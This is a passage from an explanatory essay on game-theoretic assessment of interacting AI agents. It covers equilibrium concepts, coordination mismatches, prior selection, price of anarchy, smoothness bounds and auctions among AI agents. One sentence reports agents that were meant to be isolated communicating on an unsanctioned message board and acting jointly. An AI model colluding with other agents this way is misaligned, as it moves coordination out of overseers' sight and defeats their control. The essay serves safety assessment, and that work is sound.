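A developer could in theory exploit this problem. An agent with unlimited memory could offer its counterpart terms that keep improving the longer the counterpart waits, provided it does not wait forever. Whatever finite wait the counterpart chooses, a longer one would be better, so it has no best reply and there is not even a Nash equilibrium. Real agents have limited memory, but a mathematical model of an agent may leave out that limit.

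Brice's repair, called *achaotic* rational verification, tests the agent against the responses that are as close to rational as possible. An ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium is a profile in which, after any history, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. The procedure finds the smallest ε for which such a profile exists and requires the property to hold in all the profiles at that level. In the game where A and B take turns, the smallest ε is 1. In one profile at that level, each agent closes at its first opportunity. A gets 1 and could get 2 by waiting, while B has nothing to gain. The smallest ε is also 1 in Brice's example, and every response at that level gives the Leader 0, so the Leader now fails the test, as it should.

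The repair makes the problem moderately harder. For agents with average payoffs, it goes from coNP-complete to P^NP-complete, where P^NP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can query a solver for NP problems. The algorithm uses these queries to narrow down ε by binary search, then makes one more to check the property. Among the kinds of game that Brice studies, and for agents with finite memory, only the combination of average payoffs and subgame perfection needs this repair.

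### Agents that deviate together

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, but a group might gain by changing strategies together. AI agents can form groups that nobody planned. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and acted jointly.

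*Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) proposes a stricter standard for this case, *strong secure equilibrium*, for protocols that exchange goods or messages. A group's joint change of strategy is a *harmful deviation* if it leaves someone outside the group worse off and no member worse off. A strong secure equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no group, including a group of one, has a harmful deviation.

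The definition covers groups, and it also covers an agent that harms others at no gain to itself. For example, if A switches from the mixed equilibrium of the one-round checking game to skipping every time, A still expects 8/3, but B's expected payoff falls from 8/3 to 2/3. The mixed strategies are still a Nash equilibrium because A gains nothing by switching, but the switch is a harmful deviation.

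Brice illustrates the concept with three traders, Adélaïde, Barthélémy and Capucine, who each have an endless supply of items to send to the other two. They have no trusted third party, so they take turns acting as intermediary, and each stops trading with anyone who breaks the rules. Suppose Capucine helps Adélaïde take an item from Barthélémy without sending one back. Barthélémy then stops trading with both of them. Adélaïde is better off, but Capucine has taken nothing for herself and has lost a trading partner, so she has no reason to help. This protection depends on future trade, because Capucine would have nothing to lose if the traders expected to meet only once.

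The same definition can represent very different agents. An assessor can model a fully hostile agent as one that always counts as unharmed, so it is free to join any attack, and a trusted agent as one that counts as harmed whenever any other agent is, so it never joins.

Strong secure equilibrium, however, would not exclude the unsafe pattern in the checking game. Both-skip passes because A loses if it changes its strategy alone, and if A and B change together, there is nobody outside the group to harm. The older concept of *strong equilibrium* requires that no group can make a change that benefits its members. It excludes both-skip, since A and B would each gain 2 by switching together. But it assumes that they can coordinate this switch, which agents from different developers may be unable to do.

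### Sound agents in different equilibria

Two cars that approach each other on a narrow road can both keep left or both keep right. Both conventions are equilibria, and the cars pass safely under either, so the property "no collision" passes A-Nash if the drivers use pure strategies. These equilibria need no threats and are also strong secure equilibria. But the cars will collide if one driver keeps left and the other keeps right.

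This is a mismatch, as when A checks and B skips in the checking game. A mismatch is usually not an equilibrium, so A-Nash does not examine it. Repeating the game gives the agents a chance to recover, but they may settle into an unsafe equilibrium. Suppose B always skips, and A checks until B first skips, then skips forever. A gets 0 in the first round, and from the second round on both agents skip, which is the unsafe equilibrium.

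Hammond and colleagues point out that this difficulty does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. An equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees its payoff whatever the opponent does. In the invoice game, for example, an agent that picks each invoice with probability 1/2 wins half the time against any opponent. A developer can therefore build a very strong player without knowing who its opponent will be. When agents have interests in common, there may be many good but incompatible solutions, and the developer has to know which one the other agent will follow.

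Hammond and colleagues tested this with driving. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle through, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A vision model described the scene in words, and the two driving models, which had no earlier contact, each chose an action such as "move to right lane". The simulation counted as a failure if their moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance. The fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while two models without the fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40.

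A high failure rate is unsurprising because the researchers trained the models on conflicting rules. The experiment still clearly shows a problem that testing one agent at a time would miss, since each model followed a rule that works well in its own country. Testing two copies of the American model together would have been useful, because the fine-tuning itself might account for some of the failures. Hammond and colleagues also note that the set-up leaves out complex sensors and continuous control. They expect better communication to solve many coordination problems of this kind, but not those where agents have to act in a split second or where communicating would take too many resources.

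### Developers as the players

A mismatch begins before the agents meet, when their developers decide how to build them. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, therefore treats the developers as the players and the agents as their moves. In this *learning game*, each developer i deploys an agent once, and the agent then acts on the developer's behalf for the rest of time. The agent is a learning algorithm σᵢ, which chooses an action on the basis of everything it has observed. Write Vᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for developer i's expected long-run payoff when the others deploy σ₋ᵢ. The agents form a *learning equilibrium* if, for every developer i,

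Vᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every algorithm σ′ᵢ that developer i could have deployed.

Clifton would ideally like two guarantees. The agents' behaviour should be the best possible by some measure of overall welfare that the developers accept as fair, and the agents should be in equilibrium, so that no developer would have gained by deploying a different agent. But many sets of agents may satisfy both conditions, and if each developer picks its agent from a different set, the resulting combination may satisfy neither.

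Clifton's example is a repeated, lopsided version of the game of Chicken, in which each player can yield or go ahead and the worst outcome is for neither to yield. Clifton's averages imply that players 1 and 2 get −1.5 and 2 when only player 1 yields, and 5 and −1 when only player 2 yields. If they take turns yielding, they average 1.75 and 0.5. For their payoffs to be equal, player 1 has to yield twelve times for every seven times player 2 does, and each then averages about 0.9. Both arrangements are equilibria of the repeated game, and a reasonable person could call either fair.

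Player 1 does better by taking turns and player 2 does better with equal payoffs, so each developer might well favour the idea of fairness that suits it. If each builds its agent accordingly, player 1's agent goes ahead in half of the rounds and player 2's agent in 12/19 of them. Even if the schedules overlap as little as possible, both agents go ahead in 5/38 of the rounds, or about 13%. Each agent may then classify the other's behaviour as a breach of a fair arrangement and start to punish it, which could make the outcome worse.

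### A threat carried out by mistake

Agents may also disagree about facts that only one of them knows. In another of Clifton's examples, a Threatener threatens to do something drastic unless a Target hands over some resources. The Target does not know whether the Threatener has committed itself to carrying out the threat. Let p be the probability the Target assigns to this commitment, and let p* be the Threatener's estimate of p.

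Suppose giving in costs the Target g, and suffering the threat costs it c. The Target gives in if p × c is greater than g. A committed Threatener makes the threat only if it expects the Target to give in, which means that p* × c is greater than g. It then has to carry out the threat if the Target refuses, so this happens when

p* > g/c > p.

For instance, suppose the Target loses 2 by giving in and 10 if the threat is carried out, so g/c is 0.2. If the Threatener believes p is 0.3 but p is actually 0.1, the Threatener makes the threat, the Target refuses, and both get the worst outcome in the game.

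The usual solution concept for games with private information, *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, assumes that the players start with the same probabilities. Here this means that p* equals p, so the condition can never hold. An assessor who examined every Bayesian Nash equilibrium would correctly find that no committed agent ever has to carry out a threat, but this finding would not cover two agents whose developers had given them different starting assumptions. Clifton calls the choice of these assumptions the *prior selection problem*. The developers could agree in advance on how their agents will calculate such probabilities from evidence that both can see. Averaging the probabilities that the agents report would not be enough, because the Target would gain by understating its own.

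In the comments under *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Rohin Shah objected that talk of equilibria and priors obscures the simpler problem that an agent does not know who its partner is. If the developers could coordinate fully, they would build one agent instead of two, or at least make sure the two matched. If they cannot, Shah would rather have agents that cope with an unfamiliar partner than a theory that assumes everyone behaves optimally. A reply argued that many developers may deploy many agents whatever anyone prefers, and that this has advantages, such as having no single point of failure. Developers might also agree on a few things but be unable to cover every situation their agents will meet, so an agent could know a lot about its partner and still fail to coordinate.

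Shah seems right that a mismatch is a special case of not knowing one's partner. It is still worth assessing separately, because it can occur even when neither agent has a defect, so an assessor who looked only for irrational or badly trained agents would miss it.

### Providers that advise both sides

Clifton's developers each deploy a single agent, but one company's model may act for many clients, including both parties to the same transaction. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. In its model, a few providers each advise a share of a large population of clients. The clients meet at random to play many copies of a base game, and they follow their provider's advice. Each provider tries to maximise the total payoff of its own clients.

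If every provider advises clients in only one role, for example only buyers or only sellers, the equilibria produce the same overall behaviour as the base game's equilibria. New equilibria can appear when a provider advises clients in both roles, because some of its clients then meet each other and the provider considers how they affect one another.

Shaki and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma. Two clients who cooperate get −2 each, and two who defect get −4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. In the base game, the only equilibrium is for both to defect. In their example, one provider advises 90% of the clients in each role and another advises the remaining 10%. The only equilibrium is then for the large provider to tell all its clients to cooperate and for the small one to tell all its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average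 −2.3, while the small provider's clients, who mostly meet cooperators, average −0.4.

Since 90% of the clients in each role cooperate, both cooperate in 81% of the games. An assessor who treated the clients as the players would have concluded that at least one client defects in every equilibrium. The difference matters if the clients are rival sellers and "cooperating" means keeping prices high.

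The same model gives a more welcome result for the checking game. Suppose one of two providers advises a share s of the clients in each role. If the other provider tells its clients to skip, the first provider's clients average 4s if they check and 2 if they skip. So once s is above 1/2, the first provider does better by telling its clients to check, and both-skip is no longer an equilibrium between the providers. The second provider then also does best by telling its clients to check, which earns them 4 each. Both-check is therefore the only equilibrium, so "both agents check" passes A-Nash if the players are the providers but fails it if they are the clients.

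Repetition widens the set of equilibria here too. Shaki and colleagues prove a folk theorem for providers, in which any feasible payoffs that give each provider more than it can guarantee itself can be approximately achieved in some approximate equilibrium. The proof is harder than usual because the providers see only how often clients take each action, not whose clients took it. If slightly too many clients skip, the other providers cannot tell whom to punish. The proof therefore puts one provider under review at a time and has it make test moves at random, secret moments. If another provider is deviating, its deviation will sooner or later coincide with a test, and the combined change will be larger than the provider under review could have caused alone. The review then moves to the next provider. If the provider under review deviates much more often than the tests require, the others punish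 it.

The model assumes that clients obey their provider and cannot switch to another. It also assumes that providers optimise for their clients as a group, whereas today's AI models are mostly designed to give each user a good answer. Shaki and colleagues describe the work as forward-looking and do not claim that providers already behave this way.

### Safety against every behaviour

Many of these gaps come from looking only at equilibria, so an assessor might instead require an agent to be safe whatever the other agents do. This is reasonable for some systems, such as Brice's example of a hospital lift, which should reach every requested floor even if a mischievous child keeps pressing the button for floor 1.

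For other systems the requirement is too strict. Brice considers a self-driving car that must above all avoid killing anyone and should, if possible, reach its destination. If the car has to be safe even when all other drivers conspire to kill its passenger, its best strategy is to stay in the garage. The same problem arises in the checking game, where A cannot guarantee that both agents check because B can always skip. If A's company wants to be certain that no unchecked deal takes place, it has to keep its agent out of such deals.

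Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, proposes a compromise between assuming that the other agent is rational and assuming the worst. In a *safe equilibrium*, as A's developer would use it, B behaves irrationally with probability r, in which case it plays the strategy that is worst for A. With probability 1 − r, B plays a best reply to A. A plays a best reply to this combination. Ganzfried proves that such an equilibrium exists for every value of r, and that finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium when r is below 1. An "irrational" opponent can be one that has a different model of the game or has calculated a different Nash equilibrium, so the concept allows for a mismatch between the agents.

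In Ganzfried's version of Chicken, each driver gets −10 in a crash and 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time. That strategy is also part of a safe equilibrium if r, the probability that the other driver behaves arbitrarily rather than rationally, is at most 10%. Above 10%, the driver should always swerve, so guarding against an irrational driver makes a crash less likely.

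In the checking game, caution has the opposite effect. Whatever A does, its payoff is lowest if B skips. Since A needs B to check with probability at least 2/3, checking can be part of a safe equilibrium only if r is at most 1/3. If r is higher, A must skip. Skipping is also part of a safe equilibrium at every lower r, so using safe equilibrium does not rule out the unsafe pattern even when A has little reason for suspicion. Ganzfried suggests choosing a larger r where lives are at stake. In this game, a developer who followed that advice and set r above 1/3 would guarantee its own agent a payoff of at least 2 but also ensure that the two agents never both check.

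## How much is lost in the worst and the best equilibrium

The answer to A-Nash is the same whether an unsafe equilibrium costs the agents a few cents or ruins them. Economists and computer scientists have two standard measures of the loss, and both compare an equilibrium with the best result the agents could have produced together.

### Two ratios

Let W(s) be the total payoff of all the agents under the strategy profile s, and let OPT be the highest total that any profile gives, whether or not it is an equilibrium. Then

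- **price of anarchy** = (lowest W(s) in any equilibrium) / OPT
- **price of stability** = (highest W(s) in any equilibrium) / OPT

If no total is negative, both ratios lie between 0 and 1, and 1 means that nothing is lost. For costs, the price of anarchy is the highest equilibrium cost divided by the lowest possible cost, so it is at least 1 and a higher figure is worse. Some papers also invert the ratio for payoffs. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026), for example, divides the best total by the equilibrium total, so its bound of e/(e − 1), about 1.58, means that every equilibrium achieves at least 63% of the best total.

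In the checking game, OPT is 8.

| Profile | Total payoff | Share of OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Both check | 8 | 1 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 5.33 | 2/3 |
| Both skip | 4 | 1/2 |
| Only one checks (not an equilibrium) | 3 | 3/8 |

The price of stability is therefore 1 and the price of anarchy is 1/2. Repeating the game changes neither, because the highest and lowest equilibrium totals per round are still 8 and 4. A mismatch, shown in the last row, has a lower total than any equilibrium, so the outcome can be worse than the price of anarchy suggests.

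Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) introduced the ratio of the worst equilibrium to the optimum in *Worst-case Equilibria* and called it the coordination ratio. Earlier work had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou chose the worst, a natural choice because they wanted to know how much the Internet loses when no authority coordinates its users. In their simplest example, two agents each send one job over one of two identical links. If each picks a link at random, neither can gain by doing anything else, and both jobs end up on the same link half the time. The busier link then carries 1.5 jobs on average, against 1 if the agents take different links, so the ratio is 3/2. Taking different links is also an equilibrium, so the agents lose only because they have not agreed which link each will take.

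In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues make the case for looking at the best equilibrium. They point out that agents in a network usually interact through a protocol, which in effect proposes a solution that each agent can accept or reject. A sensible designer proposes the best solution that no agent wants to leave. The price of stability is a ratio that measures how much worse this solution is than the best solution overall. It is relevant only if somebody can propose such a solution and have the agents follow it.

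### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example of an inefficient equilibrium in 1920. Two roads connect the same two towns. The wide road always takes an hour, and the narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of all drivers who use it. There are so many drivers that no single one noticeably affects traffic.

The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so in equilibrium everyone uses it and everyone spends an hour. If a share x took the narrow road and the rest took the wide one, the average time would be

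x · x + (1 − x) · 1,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

The price of stability is also 4/3. Roughgarden (2007) explains in *Routing Games* that all equilibria in games of this kind have the same total travel time, so there is no better equilibrium to steer the drivers toward. The ratio never exceeds 4/3 in a road network with many drivers, each a tiny share of the traffic, if the time on each road has the form ax + b. It can be much higher if delays rise more steeply. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, everyone still uses it and spends an hour, but the best split would send about 79% of drivers that way and cut the average to about 0.28 hours. The ratio is then about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the exponent rises.

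Braess's paradox, a related example, shows that adding a seemingly useful feature to a system of agents can make every agent worse off. Drivers choose between two routes, each made up of one road that always takes 1 hour and one that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. They split evenly and spend 1.5 hours. Engineers then build an instant shortcut between the midpoints of the two routes, which lets each driver take both of the x-hour roads. Any one driver saves time by taking the shortcut, so all of them do, and everyone now spends 2 hours. A developer who tested the shortcut with a single agent would have measured that initial time saving and missed the later slowdown.

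### When the two prices are far apart

The two prices are equal in Pigou's example and differ by a factor of two in the checking game. Anshelevich and colleagues study a game in which that factor can be as large as the number of agents. Each of n agents needs a connection through a network, every link has a fixed cost, and the agents who use a link split its cost equally.

Suppose n agents all want to connect the same two points, and there are two links, one costing 1 and the other costing n. Agents using the same link split its cost equally. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1. An agent that switched to the cheap link alone would also pay 1, so it has no reason to switch. The total cost is n when it could have been 1, so the price of anarchy is n. But everyone using the cheap link is also an equilibrium, with each agent paying 1/n, so the price of stability is 1. As with both-skip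 in the checking game, the agents are stuck in the bad equilibrium only because none of them gains by switching alone.

In other networks, even the best equilibrium costs much more than the cheapest arrangement. Suppose three agents can either split the cost of a shared link, which is 1.01, or use private links that cost 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Sharing is cheapest overall, and each agent would pay about 0.337. But the agent whose private link costs 1/3 does slightly better by leaving. The other two would then pay 0.505 each, so the agent whose link costs 1/2 also leaves, and the last agent prefers its own link at 1 to paying 1.01 alone. The only equilibrium therefore costs 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. With n agents, the same construction gives an equilibrium cost of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, the harmonic number H(n).

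Anshelevich and colleagues prove that the price of stability in this game is never higher than H(n). For 100 agents, H(n) is about 5.2, while the price of anarchy can be 100. Their proof uses a *potential function*, a single number that falls whenever any agent makes a move that saves it money. For a profile S in which xₑ agents use link e at cost cₑ, the potential is

Φ(S) = the sum over all links in use of cₑ · (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/xₑ).

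An agent that joins a link with k users pays cₑ/(k + 1) and raises Φ by the same amount. An agent that leaves a link lowers Φ by the share it was paying, so a move that saves an agent some amount lowers Φ by that amount.

Now start from the cheapest possible network and let agents switch one at a time whenever they can save. Φ falls at every step and there are finitely many profiles, so the process must stop, and it stops at an equilibrium. Φ is always at least the total cost and at most H(n) times the total cost. Hence

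final cost ≤ final Φ ≤ starting Φ ≤ H(n) · OPT.

The proof also shows how to reach a good equilibrium by starting at the optimum and letting the agents adjust. But the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of agents, and deciding whether an equilibrium below a given cost exists is NP-hard.

### The smoothness bound

The price of anarchy applies only to agents that have reached an equilibrium, and a common objection is that real agents may never reach one. Roughgarden (2015) partly answered this objection in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*. Many price-of-anarchy proofs follow one template, which assumes equilibrium in only one line, and a much weaker assumption can replace it there.

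Write Cᵢ(s) for agent i's cost under the profile s, and C(s) for the sum of all the agents' costs. A game is *(λ, μ)-smooth* if, for every two profiles s and s*,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s).

The left side of the condition is the sum of each agent's loss when it alone switches from its part in s to its part in s*. The condition limits how much the other agents' behaviour can hurt an agent that plays its part in s*.

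Let s be an equilibrium and s* the cheapest profile, and suppose μ is below 1. Then:

1. C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s), by the definition of C.
2. Σᵢ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ), because in an equilibrium no agent can lower its cost by switching alone.
3. Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s), by smoothness.

So C(s) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s). Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − μ gives

C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*).

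The best-known application is to *congestion games*, in which agents choose among shared resources such as servers or roads, and the delay on each resource depends on how many agents use it. Suppose the delay is ax + b when x agents use the resource, with a and b not negative. Let x be the number of users under s and y the number under s*. If one agent switches to this resource while the others keep their choices, the resource has at most x + 1 users, so the agent's delay there is at most a(x + 1) + b. The left-hand side of the smoothness condition counts this delay once for each of the y agents that use the resource under s*, so the resource adds at most y · (a(x + 1) + b).

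For all whole numbers x and y from 0 upwards,

y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x².

Multiplying by a and adding the terms in b gives

y · (a(x + 1) + b) ≤ (5/3) · (ay + b)y + (1/3) · (ax + b)x.

The resource contributes (ay + b)y to C(s*) and (ax + b)x to C(s). Summing over all resources shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so the price of anarchy is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2.

This bound cannot be improved. *Routing Games* includes an example with four agents, each of which can travel directly or by a detour. If all go directly, they are in equilibrium and their total delay is 4. All taking their detours is also an equilibrium, since no agent can shorten its own trip by switching alone, but the total delay is then 10. The bound is higher than Pigou's 4/3 because each of these agents is large enough to affect the others.

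### Agents that learn without settling down

A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a looser version of the correlated equilibrium, where a mediator privately instructs each agent. In the coarse version, an agent must decide whether to obey before it hears its instruction, and if it opts out it must commit to one fixed strategy. Formally, a probability distribution over profiles is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every agent i and every fixed strategy s′ᵢ,

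E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)],

where E is the average over profiles drawn from the distribution.

In Roughgarden's example, four agents share six servers, numbered 0 to 5, and the delay on a server equals its number of users. A mediator randomly picks either the even or the odd servers, then spreads the agents over those three so that one server gets two agents. The average delay is 1.5. An agent would also average 1.5 if it opted out and committed to any one server, so it gains nothing by doing so. But an agent told to use server 2 knows that server 3 is empty and could cut its delay to 1 by switching to it. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

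These equilibria matter because learning agents produce them. An agent's *regret* after T rounds is its average cost so far, minus the average cost it would have had by always playing the best fixed strategy against the same choices by the others. In *no-regret learning*, regret shrinks to zero or below as T grows, and several simple algorithms guarantee this. Agents that learn this way need not settle on one profile. They would have no regret, for example, if they cycled forever through the profiles in the server example. But in the long run, the frequencies of the profiles they play come arbitrarily close to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

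The smoothness proof carries over almost unchanged to agents without regret. Line 2 compares each agent's action with one fixed alternative, its part in s*, and an agent without regret does at least as well on average as it would have done with that alternative. Lines 1 and 3 hold in every round because smoothness applies to all profiles, not only equilibria. Average cost is therefore at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum, plus an error that vanishes over time. In linear congestion games, the bound of 2.5 holds for such agents even if they never reach a Nash equilibrium. The bound also rises only gradually for agents that are nearly in equilibrium. If no agent can cut its cost by more than about a tenth, it rises to about 2.9.

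Applied to the checking game, the template gives a weaker result than the true price of anarchy. For payoffs, the smoothness condition is

Σᵢ uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λ · W(s*) − μ · W(s),

and it guarantees a share λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum. With both-check as s*, the best constants are λ = 2 and μ = 4, which guarantee 2/5. A direct argument does better. An agent that always skips gets at least 2 in every round, so an agent without regret must average at least 2, and the pair must average at least 4. The figure of 1/2 therefore holds for learning agents as well.

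No-regret learning also limits how often only one agent checks. If A had skipped in every round where it checked, it would have gained 2 in each round where it checked alone and lost 1 in each round where both checked. For A to have no regret, joint checks must therefore be at least twice as common as rounds in which only A checks. Similarly, if A had checked in every round where it skipped, it would have gained 1 in each round where only B checked and lost 2 in each round where both skipped, so rounds in which both skip must be at least half as common as rounds in which only B checks. The same conditions hold with A and B exchanged. Together they keep rounds in which only one agent checks to at most 4/9 of the total in the long run, which is their share in the mixed equilibrium. They do not exclude the unsafe pattern, because two agents that skip forever also have no regret.

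A price of anarchy calculated for pure equilibria may not hold when agents randomize. When agents each choose one of several parallel links with linear delays, the ratio is at most 4/3 for pure equilibria, but it reaches 3/2 with just two agents who pick links at random. An assessor who relies on a published ratio should check which kinds of equilibrium it covers.

It is also unclear how well the no-regret assumption fits language model agents. A model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier deals does not learn from them, and it could repeat a bad choice indefinitely. But the theorem does not require any particular learning algorithm, so an assessor who has logs and knows the payoffs could measure regret directly. Low regret is not always desirable, because learning that removes regret would also remove cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two agents that cooperate in every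 round both have regret, since the measure takes the other agent's choices as fixed and each would have earned more by defecting against those choices.

### Auctions among AI agents

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, Google DeepMind and Google Research, 2026) applies these ideas to a market in which AI agents bid to answer users' prompts. An agent's value for a prompt is its expected reward for the answer minus the cost of producing it. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform and answers the prompt.

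An agent that bids its full value gains nothing by winning, so it bids less, which economists call *shading*. Shading does no harm if all agents shade equally, but otherwise the prompt can go to an agent that values it less. For example, an agent that values the prompt at 10 and expects weak rivals might bid 5 and lose to an agent that values it at 8 and bids 6. Payments only move money between the agents and the platform, so total welfare is the winner's value, which is 8 here but could have been 10.

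The loss is limited because each agent could always bid half its value. Let v be the highest value for a prompt, and suppose the agent with that value bid v/2. It would either win and gain v/2, or lose to a bid of at least v/2 that the platform is already collecting. Its gain from this bid plus the platform's existing revenue is therefore at least v/2. No agent loses money by bidding half its value, and in equilibrium each agent expects at least as much as that bid would give it. Welfare is the sum of the agents' gains and the revenue, so on average it is at least half the optimum. Replacing v/2 with a suitably randomised bid raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, whatever the agents' values and however they are correlated. This is a smoothness argument, and *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) extends such guarantees to no-regret learners whose values change at random from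 round to round.

A platform can use the 63% guarantee without knowing the agents' values. This is an advantage over rational verification, which needs a goal for every agent and so runs into the joint evaluation gap. If the values are independent, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e², about 86.5%. Neither figure improves when only the best equilibrium is considered, because in the worst markets even the best equilibrium loses that much.

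Trivedi and colleagues argue that markets for AI agents should do better than these worst cases, because several models are often almost equally good. Suppose the second-highest value is always at least a fraction α of the expected highest value. Competition then keeps the winning bid above that floor, and the agents also secure at least 63% of whatever welfare lies above it. The guarantee becomes

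(1 − 1/e) + α/e,

which is about 82% when α is 1/2. A less reliable floor gives less protection. If two agents reach 90% of the expected highest value in 90% of cases, the guarantee stays at about 63%, but with four such agents it is 74% and with sixteen it is 84%. A platform can create a floor itself by entering its own model in the auction and bidding that model's full value.

They tested this on 110 of the 112 language models in EmbedLLM, a dataset of the models' scored answers to more than 30,000 prompts. A program, rather than the models themselves, set the bids. It estimated each model's value for each prompt from the model's accuracy and size, then computed approximate equilibrium bids within 20 clusters of similar prompts. It computed these bids once for a typical equilibrium and once for an adversarial one, in which each agent repeatedly chose the bid that was worst for welfare among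 those that gave it a payoff within 5% of its best.

| How prompts are allocated | Share of optimal welfare, all prompts | Share in the rule's worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.2% | 8.3% |
| Always to the best single model | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| To the best model for each cluster | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| Auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| Auction, adversarial equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |

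The guarantee for this market, calculated from the models' values, was 79.9%. The program might have missed a worse equilibrium than the adversarial one, so an assessor can rely on 79.9% but not on 98.8%. Smaller markets can lose more. When one strong model competed with three weak ones, the adversarial equilibrium lost 5.1% of welfare. Replacing one weak model with a second strong one cut the loss to 0.8%.

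These are good results for market efficiency, but they have little bearing on whether the answers are safe. In the model, users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them, so their net benefit is always zero. The model also leaves out effects on anyone else, so the auction would still score 99.2% if every winning answer harmed a bystander.

### A good ratio with disasters, and a poor one without

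An equilibrium can be unsafe despite a high ratio, even when no outsiders are involved. In another story for the checking game, every deal is worth 4.1 to each company and a check costs the agent 0.1. Unless both agents check, one deal in 1,000 goes badly wrong and costs each company 200, or 0.2 per deal on average. The payoffs are then as follows.

| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 4, 4 | 3.8, 3.9 |
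| **A skips** | 3.9, 3.8 | 3.9, 3.9 |

Both-check and both-skip are still equilibria, as is a mixed one in which each agent checks half the time. The lowest equilibrium total is 7.8 and the optimum is 8, so the price of anarchy is 97.5%. Yet if both agents skip, they would cause 1,000 disasters in a million deals. The property "both agents check" fails in the same equilibrium as before, even though the ratio has risen from 50% to 97.5%. Adding up expected payoffs allows many small savings to offset a rare disaster.

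The ratio can also be poor when nothing unsafe happens. Suppose the agents must use the same settlement procedure, old or new, to make a deal, and both procedures include a full check. If both use the new one, each gets 10. If both use the old one, each gets 1. If they differ, there is no deal and each gets 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent picks the new procedure with probability 1/11 and has an expected payoff of 10/11 instead of 10, so the price of anarchy is 1/11, or about 9%. The companies have a good reason to fix this system because of the lost payoff, but not for safety, since no unchecked deal ever goes through.

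A more basic difficulty is that the ratio depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 100 to every payoff in the original checking game changes nobody's incentives, but it raises the price of anarchy from 4/8 to 204/208, or 98%. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) make this point about traffic in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*. If every driver in Pigou's example first had to spend 10 hours on the same access road, the ratio would fall from 1.33 to 1.02, although the choice between the two roads would waste as much time as before.

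Shilov and colleagues propose measuring each agent's gain from the point at which it would rather withdraw. If each company in the checking game could get 1 by completing the deal by telephone, both-skip would give each company 1 more than that and both-check 3 more, so the ratio would be 1/3. This removes the arbitrary starting point, but the assessor has to know what each company's alternative is worth. If the agents' units are not comparable either, they multiply the gains instead of adding them, so that the comparison between profiles doesn't depend on whether one company counts in dollars and another in cents.

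### Writing harm into the objective

An obvious remedy is to subtract harm from the total. In the earlier example of two rival sellers, counting the buyers' losses makes both-check the worst equilibrium. Its total is 3, against 4 for both-skip, so the price of anarchy is 3/4. Subtracting harm changes the score but not the agents' payoffs, so the equilibria stay the same.

This can make the ratio meaningless. If each joint check cost buyers 9 instead of 5, the total for both-check would be −1 and the ratio −1/4. It can also invalidate the smoothness bound. Line 1 of the proof still works if the objective is larger than the sum of the agents' payoffs, as in an auction, where the platform's revenue counts too, but it fails if the objective is smaller, as it is once harm to outsiders is subtracted. The guarantee for learning agents then no longer follows unless the agents have to pay for the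 harm, which would change the game.

The result also depends on how heavily harm is weighted. In the example with a ratio of 97.5%, suppose each disaster also does harm valued at L to outsiders. The total when both skip is then 7.8 − L/1,000. The price of anarchy is 85% if L is 1,000, 47.5% if L is 4,000, and negative if L is above 7,800. Someone who wanted a system to pass could choose a value of L that let it pass.

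Counting only disasters avoids the need for a price, but it leaves the ratio undefined, because both-check causes no disasters and the denominator is therefore zero. A more useful figure is the highest expected harm in any equilibrium, here one disaster per 1,000 deals, which an assessor can compare with a limit. Setting the limit at zero gives the A-Nash test for the property "no disaster occurs", while a higher limit allows equilibria whose risk is small enough to accept. At any limit, the worst equilibrium still counts in full, however unlikely the agents are to reach it.

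## Theories of which equilibrium will be reached

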